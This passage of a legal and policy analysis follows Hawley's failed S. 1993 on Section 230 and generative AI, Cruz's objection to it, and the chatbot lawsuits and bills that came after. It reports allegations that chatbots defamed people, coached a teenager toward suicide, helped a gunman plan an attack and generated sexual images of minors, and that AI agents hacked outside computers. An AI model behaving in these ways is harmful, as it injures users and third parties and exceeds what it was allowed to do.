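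Two of his other complaints had little to do with the bill. He said that parents could not sue AI companies that scraped their children's photographs from the web to make fake images. Collecting the photographs is the company's own act, so Section 230 would be a doubtful defense, and parents would mainly need a law against collecting them. He also said that users could not sue a social media company for breaking its own terms of service by censoring them. S. 1993 would have helped those users only if generative AI had played a part in the company's decision.

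### Cruz's case

Cruz began by agreeing with much of this. He said that Big Tech was harming children and had been complicit in the most far-reaching censorship in the nation's history, and that Section 230 was too broad. He said his concerns about the bill were "both procedural and substantive".

Cruz's procedural objection was that no committee had debated the bill, heard testimony on its effects or marked it up (gone through the text and voted on amendments). He was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which had sent 22 bills to the full Senate by then, and he offered to work with Hawley on this one. Cruz had an interest in defending his committee's role, but his complaint was fair because the bill's worst problems were in its wording, which Hawley was asking the Senate to pass unamended. But Hawley had already waited six months, and Cruz, who was in the minority party and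 did not control the committee's schedule, did not promise him a hearing.

Cruz's first argument on the merits was about competition with China. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI startups that year, more than twice the total for the rest of the world and more than 14 times the total for Chinese companies. He wanted to keep that lead and thought heavy regulation of AI, which he associated with Democrats, would endanger it.

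These figures are weak evidence about the bill's likely effect. Investors had committed the money while nobody knew whether Section 230 protected chatbots, and in a year when, by Hawley's account, the companies were telling senators that it did not. The prospect of liability had evidently not deterred them. S. 1993 might have worried them more, since it would also have exposed services to claims over what their users wrote, but Cruz did not make that argument. The comparison with China may also be uneven, because Cruz himself said that China pursues AI through "government-directed funds", which a count of investment in companies could miss.

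Cruz's model for changing Section 230 was the sex-trafficking bill introduced in 2017, which became law in 2018. He was one of its original cosponsors. The bill eventually had 70 Senate cosponsors, was debated extensively in committee, and passed with only two votes against. S. 1993 started with two sponsors and had no debate. The example supports Cruz on procedure, because Congress narrowed the trafficking exception before passing it. It is weaker evidence that careful procedure leads to good law. Masnick called the law "a near total failure" that had led to deaths, and said many people wanted Congress to repeal it.

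In his last argument, Cruz said he feared that repealing Section 230 would increase censorship. Masnick thought most of the speech was confused but agreed on this point, because a company that faces expensive lawsuits over what other people write will take down more of it. S. 1993 would not have repealed Section 230, but it could have had this effect wherever generative AI was involved. A service would have lost its protection for leaving a post up but kept its good-faith protection for taking it down, so a cautious company would delete more.

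Cruz preferred to take immunity away from companies when they censor. His plan would have penalized some services for the kind of moderation that Section 230 was meant to encourage. Masnick thought the plan was plainly unconstitutional because it would force websites to carry speech. Cruz did not explain how it would apply to a chatbot, which writes its own answers and has no users' posts to censor.

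He ended by saying that the bill was "not the right solution at this time", and objected.

### Hawley's question

After Cruz's objection had defeated the request, Hawley asked him why AI should be treated differently from the big technology companies. He recalled Cruz saying at a Judiciary Committee hearing that Congress might do best to let people take those companies to court instead of looking for a thousand ways to regulate them.

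Cruz confirmed that he was "quite open to using exposure to liability" to restrain Big Tech, but he wanted to use it in a focused way to stop particular behavior, such as harming children or censoring speech. He said AI was too important an area of innovation, and that "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every technology company over AI would not be prudent.

Masnick took this to mean that Cruz was happy to allow lawsuits against social media companies but not against AI companies. That is a little unfair, because Cruz asked for targeted liability in both cases. But Cruz did not say what a targeted rule for AI would look like, and Hawley had just given examples of chatbots harming people, which was close to the behavior Cruz said he wanted to stop. Neither senator suggested an exception limited to what a company's own chatbot tells a user, which might have met Cruz's standard.

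Hawley replied that Congress could start by treating AI companies like everyone else. He said he did not want to make them more liable than other companies and was willing to debate other regulations later. He thanked Cruz for the exchange and said that senators hardly debated on the floor anymore. Neither senator had discussed the bill's definition of generative AI or the phrase "conduct underlying the claim", on which most of its effects depended.

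Cruz objected partly because the Commerce Committee had not held a hearing on S. 1993. He also opposed broad liability for AI as policy, so he might well have voted against the bill even after a hearing.

### After the objection

Several accounts describe the outcome as a vote. Cohen (2023), in *Senate Rejects Bill Stripping Section 230 Protections for AI in Landmark Vote*, reported that the Senate "shot down" the bill, though he later correctly explained that it needed to pass without objection. Tech Policy Press' legislation tracker entry, *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, describes Hawley's request as a motion to "force a vote" that the Senate rejected. Hawley had asked to pass the bill without a vote, and the Senate as a body decided nothing. The Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) described the procedure correctly.

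Cruz was the only senator to object on the floor, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions*. Other senators may also have opposed the bill, but his objection was enough to block it, and the attempt left no record of how many would have voted for it.

S. 1993 remained pending in the Commerce Committee after Cruz's objection. The committee could still have held a hearing, and Hawley could have repeated his request on any later day. GovInfo's status file still lists the referral to the committee on 14 June 2023 as the latest action. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended, and BillTrack50's *US S1993* lists it as dead on 3 January 2025. A senator would now have to introduce it again as a new bill.

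## What courts, companies and Congress have done since

The failure of S. 1993 left judges to decide whether Section 230 protects what a generative AI system produces, and few have had to. As of early December 2026, no appeals court had decided the question. Several trial judges have ruled on related questions, mostly about advertising tools and content moderation. Section 230 played no visible part in the best-known chatbot rulings so far, so the bill would probably not have changed the result.

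### Chatbot cases fought on other grounds

Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 and lost under ordinary defamation law. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's output was "probabilistic" and came with warnings, so nobody should read it as fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company also called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" that helps users write content they own. This resembles Miers's argument that the user is the real author, but OpenAI used it to deny that it had published anything to a third party. A defamation plaintiff must prove such publication, and S. 1993 would not have affected that requirement.

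The Georgia trial court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, then ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, two of the reasons were that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious. The ruling shows that an AI company can win without Section 230, though OpenAI's case took almost two years. It does not bind other courts, and a company with weaker warnings might not do as well.

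Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with a defamation suit against Google. He says its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the case proceed. She wrote that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law" but that ordinary precedents governed its early stages. She also declined to dismiss Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Claims Journal's detailed account of the 36-page decision mentions no Section 230 defense. Google can still win by disproving the allegations.

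*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was closer to the cases Hawley described on the Senate floor. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all the private injury claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument at the dismissal stage and let most of the claims proceed. According to Quinn Emanuel, the judge found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care because the risks of a humanlike chatbot were foreseeable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not reach a jury or an appeals court.

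Character.AI had not raised Section 230 as a defense. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defense probably does not work for chatbots. That may be right, but companies can omit an argument for tactical reasons, and Character.AI's choice does not bind anyone else.

Garcia's lawyers also made the defense harder to raise by attacking the product's design instead of treating the company as the publisher of particular messages. Quinn Emanuel traces this approach to older cases such as *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 Ninth Circuit decision, and argues that a claim is more likely to survive the closer it comes to challenging a system's design. Under existing law, Garcia's suit survived a motion to dismiss 17 months after Hawley told the Senate in 2023 that parents could do nothing in court.

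### OpenAI raises the defense

OpenAI raised Section 230 in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI responded on 25 November that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In the same filing, OpenAI also said Section 230 barred the family's claims, NBC News reported.

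This is hard to reconcile with what senators heard in May 2023. Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* reprints an exchange from the hearing where he and Sam Altman testified. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Altman told another senator that day that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework.

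OpenAI's filing contradicts Altman's remarks, but less than it appears to. Altman was talking about policy, and his remarks did not waive a legal defense. Lawyers also tend to list every defense they might want in an answer, because a company can lose a defense it leaves out. The filing is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI expects to win on Section 230. It does support the narrower argument for the bill, that a witness's assurance does not bind the company.

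S. 1993 would have removed the Section 230 defense in this case because the claims concern ChatGPT's own replies. The conversations took place well after the bill would have become law, so it would not have mattered that the bill does not say whether it covers earlier conduct. The parents would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault and that ChatGPT caused their son's death.

No ruling on OpenAI's defense has followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 others over ChatGPT, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put further challenges to the complaints on hold until the cases had a coordinating judge. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers for some of the other plaintiffs had asked for coordination and expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in each of their eight cases. They blamed the harm on design features,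 including ChatGPT's memory of intimate details and its tendency to affirm users' emotions. A single decision on Section 230 could now affect all 12 cases.

### Meta's advertising tools

Meta relies on Section 230 whenever victims of fraudulent ads sue it. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, complained for years about Facebook ads that used his face to sell fake investments. A California state court dismissed his suit against the company in 2022, mainly under Section 230 (Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*). He amended the complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in 2024 a judge there let part of it proceed.

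Forrest alleged that Meta's advertising tools, some of them driven by AI, helped create and target the ads. Meta answered that it had not contributed materially to the ads' content, according to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). The judge did not accept that argument at the dismissal stage, because whether Meta had contributed enough was a question of fact that required evidence.

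*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, went further. The plaintiffs lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describes how scammers used Facebook and Instagram ads to lead people into WhatsApp groups. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had generated images and text in those ads. Judge Richard Seeborg wrote, "That degree of participation is not protected by section 230."

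Seeborg went further than the Forrest ruling, which had stopped at material contribution, and accepted that AI-generated text in a scammer's ad could be Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who analyzed the ruling for the law firm Katten, call this unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit for ads that a third party made with a platform's AI tool. The same reasoning would seem to make OpenAI the creator of what ChatGPT writes for a teenager.

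*Bouck* is only a trial judge's decision about whether the allegations, if true, would defeat the Section 230 defense, so Meta can still dispute what its tools did. Overcoming Section 230 did not save the plaintiffs' case, and S. 1993 would not have changed that. They "lose anyway", according to the heading of Goldman (2026), *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

Seeborg reached the opposite conclusion about Section 230 on the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*. The law firm Finnegan points out that the rulings differed because of the allegations about Meta's part in the ads. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* are financial advisers whom scammers impersonated. They have since dropped their claims about ads and conceded that the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats, a concession Meta calls "fatal" (The Next Web (2026)). S. 1993 would probably not have helped them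 either, because if human scammers wrote the messages, Meta's AI played no part in the conduct at issue.

The bill might have done little for Forrest too. He first learned of the ads in 2019, years before Meta offered tools that could write them. A tool that only chose who saw an ad might not have met the bill's definition of generative AI, and the bill did not say whether it covered conduct from before it became law.

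### Where Section 230 still protects AI

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), the clearest win for a company using AI, a federal judge in California held that X did not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate content. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advice to online platforms from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the judge found no authority for the opposite view.

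This is the ruling S. 1993 would most plausibly have reversed. R Street's coalition had warned about such disputes. X would have kept only the good-faith protection, though it might still have won on other grounds.

Crowell & Moring builds a broader argument on such cases, comparing a platform to the owner of a pipe, who is not responsible for the water other people send through it. On this view, Section 230 protects AI that sorts or delivers users' posts without regard to their content, but the protection weakens as the AI rewrites, summarizes or recommends them. The firm advises companies to keep hosting content separate from generating it and to label AI output.

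The comparison to a pipe fits *Ryan* reasonably well but not a chatbot, which produces most of the content itself. The firm largely accepts this. It also relies on *Taamneh*, which did not interpret Section 230. The difficult cases fall between the two, such as an AI summary of customer reviews that turns several mild complaints into an accusation of fraud. Crowell & Moring wrote in August 2026 that whether Section 230 covers features like this was "an issue of first impression", meaning that no court had yet decided it.

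Appeals courts disagree even about recommendation algorithms, which predate generative AI. The Third Circuit held in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. A New York appeals court refused to follow that approach in 2025, warning that it would expose platforms to almost unlimited liability for other people's posts. Neither case involved generated content, but a court that treats a personalized feed as the platform's own speech would have little trouble treating a chatbot's answer the same way.

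Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes trial judges as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the dismissal stage when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content. The evidence is mostly two rulings, *Forrest* and *Bouck*, from one district against one company.

On 10 August 2026, in a social media case, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, complained that this takes away the law's main benefit. Companies can still ask for early dismissal, but one that loses will usually have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Many of the AI lawsuits are in California's federal courts, which are bound by the Ninth Circuit's rulings, so the decision may delay an appellate ruling on whether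 Section 230 covers AI.

### Cases that could settle it

The lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, resemble the deepfake example in the sponsors' 2023 announcement. Ashley St. Clair sued in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of her without her consent. In her complaint, she calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge, and also argues that Grok is an unsafe product. xAI sued her in Texas. In March, three Tennessee teenagers sued in California, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the teenagers' case could test how far Section 230 reaches.

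xAI could argue that users supplied both the photographs and the request. But the user did not draw the image, and the image is what makes the conduct unlawful, so the defense looks weak under the material contribution test. S. 1993 would have ruled it out completely.

So far the parties have mostly fought over procedure. xAI wants to halt a proposed class action in San José and move it to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*). In July a federal judge in California let a group of women suing over such images keep their names secret (Kim 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). No judge is known to have ruled on Section 230 in any of the Grok cases.

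In Florida, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about weapons and about when and where he would find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, her lawyers argued from the start that Section 230 should not protect the company.

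OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company mainly argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied in October that free speech does not shield OpenAI either (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the judge decides the case on whether OpenAI had a duty, the Section 230 question will again go unanswered, and S. 1993 would have made no difference.

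Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, may also decide a chatbot case. He has refused to pause a federal suit that blames ChatGPT for a murder-suicide, rejecting OpenAI's argument that a similar state case should go first (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Florida is suing OpenAI too, and in September a federal judge sent that case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

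### New bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal do not appear to have reintroduced S. 1993 after it lapsed. Since 2025 they have mostly backed bills that would create duties or new rights to sue, which S. 1993 would not have done.

Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. This would help a family like the Raines more than S. 1993, which would have left to state law whether a chatbot counts as a product. The two approaches complement each other, since a right to sue is not much use if a court finds that Section 230 blocks the claim.

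The next month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks and make it a crime to offer children chatbots that encourage suicide or solicit sexual conduct. It is much closer than S. 1993 to the targeted rules Cruz said he wanted in 2023. In December 2025, Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a broader bill that would repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal would expose websites to claims over their users' posts whether or not AI was involved.

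By the autumn of 2026 Hawley was more concerned with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, after companies disclosed that some had hacked outside computers. He announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said at a hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Section 230 has little to do with this problem. S. 1993 would not have helped a hospital whose computers were shut down by an agent, because the agent would not have been publishing anything.

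At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said that state injury law could already apply to such cases. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Blumenthal promoted another of his bills with Hawley, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Most of the Republicans present worried more about falling behind China, as Cruz had in 2023.

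None of these bills has become law. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That same week, senators said none of the rival AI bills was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Another group was negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), whereas S. 1993 would have given state law more scope.

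Child safety legislation has advanced the furthest. A Senate committee approved four bills in August 2026, some of them covering chatbots, but the House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Doing so would avoid the problem Hawley ran into in 2023, because one senator's objection cannot stop a bill that most of Congress feels it has to pass.

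Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee in January 2025 and still holds that regulation threatens American AI. He supported a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1 that July, and then proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. His committee heard testimony on Section 230 and AI in 2026, including Brad Carson's, which weakens part of his procedural complaint about S. 1993. He has given no sign of dropping his objection to broad liability.

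Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Democrats will decide which AI bills get hearings. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends, and Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. Opponents can still force a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and President Trump, who has urged Congress to hold back on regulating AI, could veto any bill that passes.
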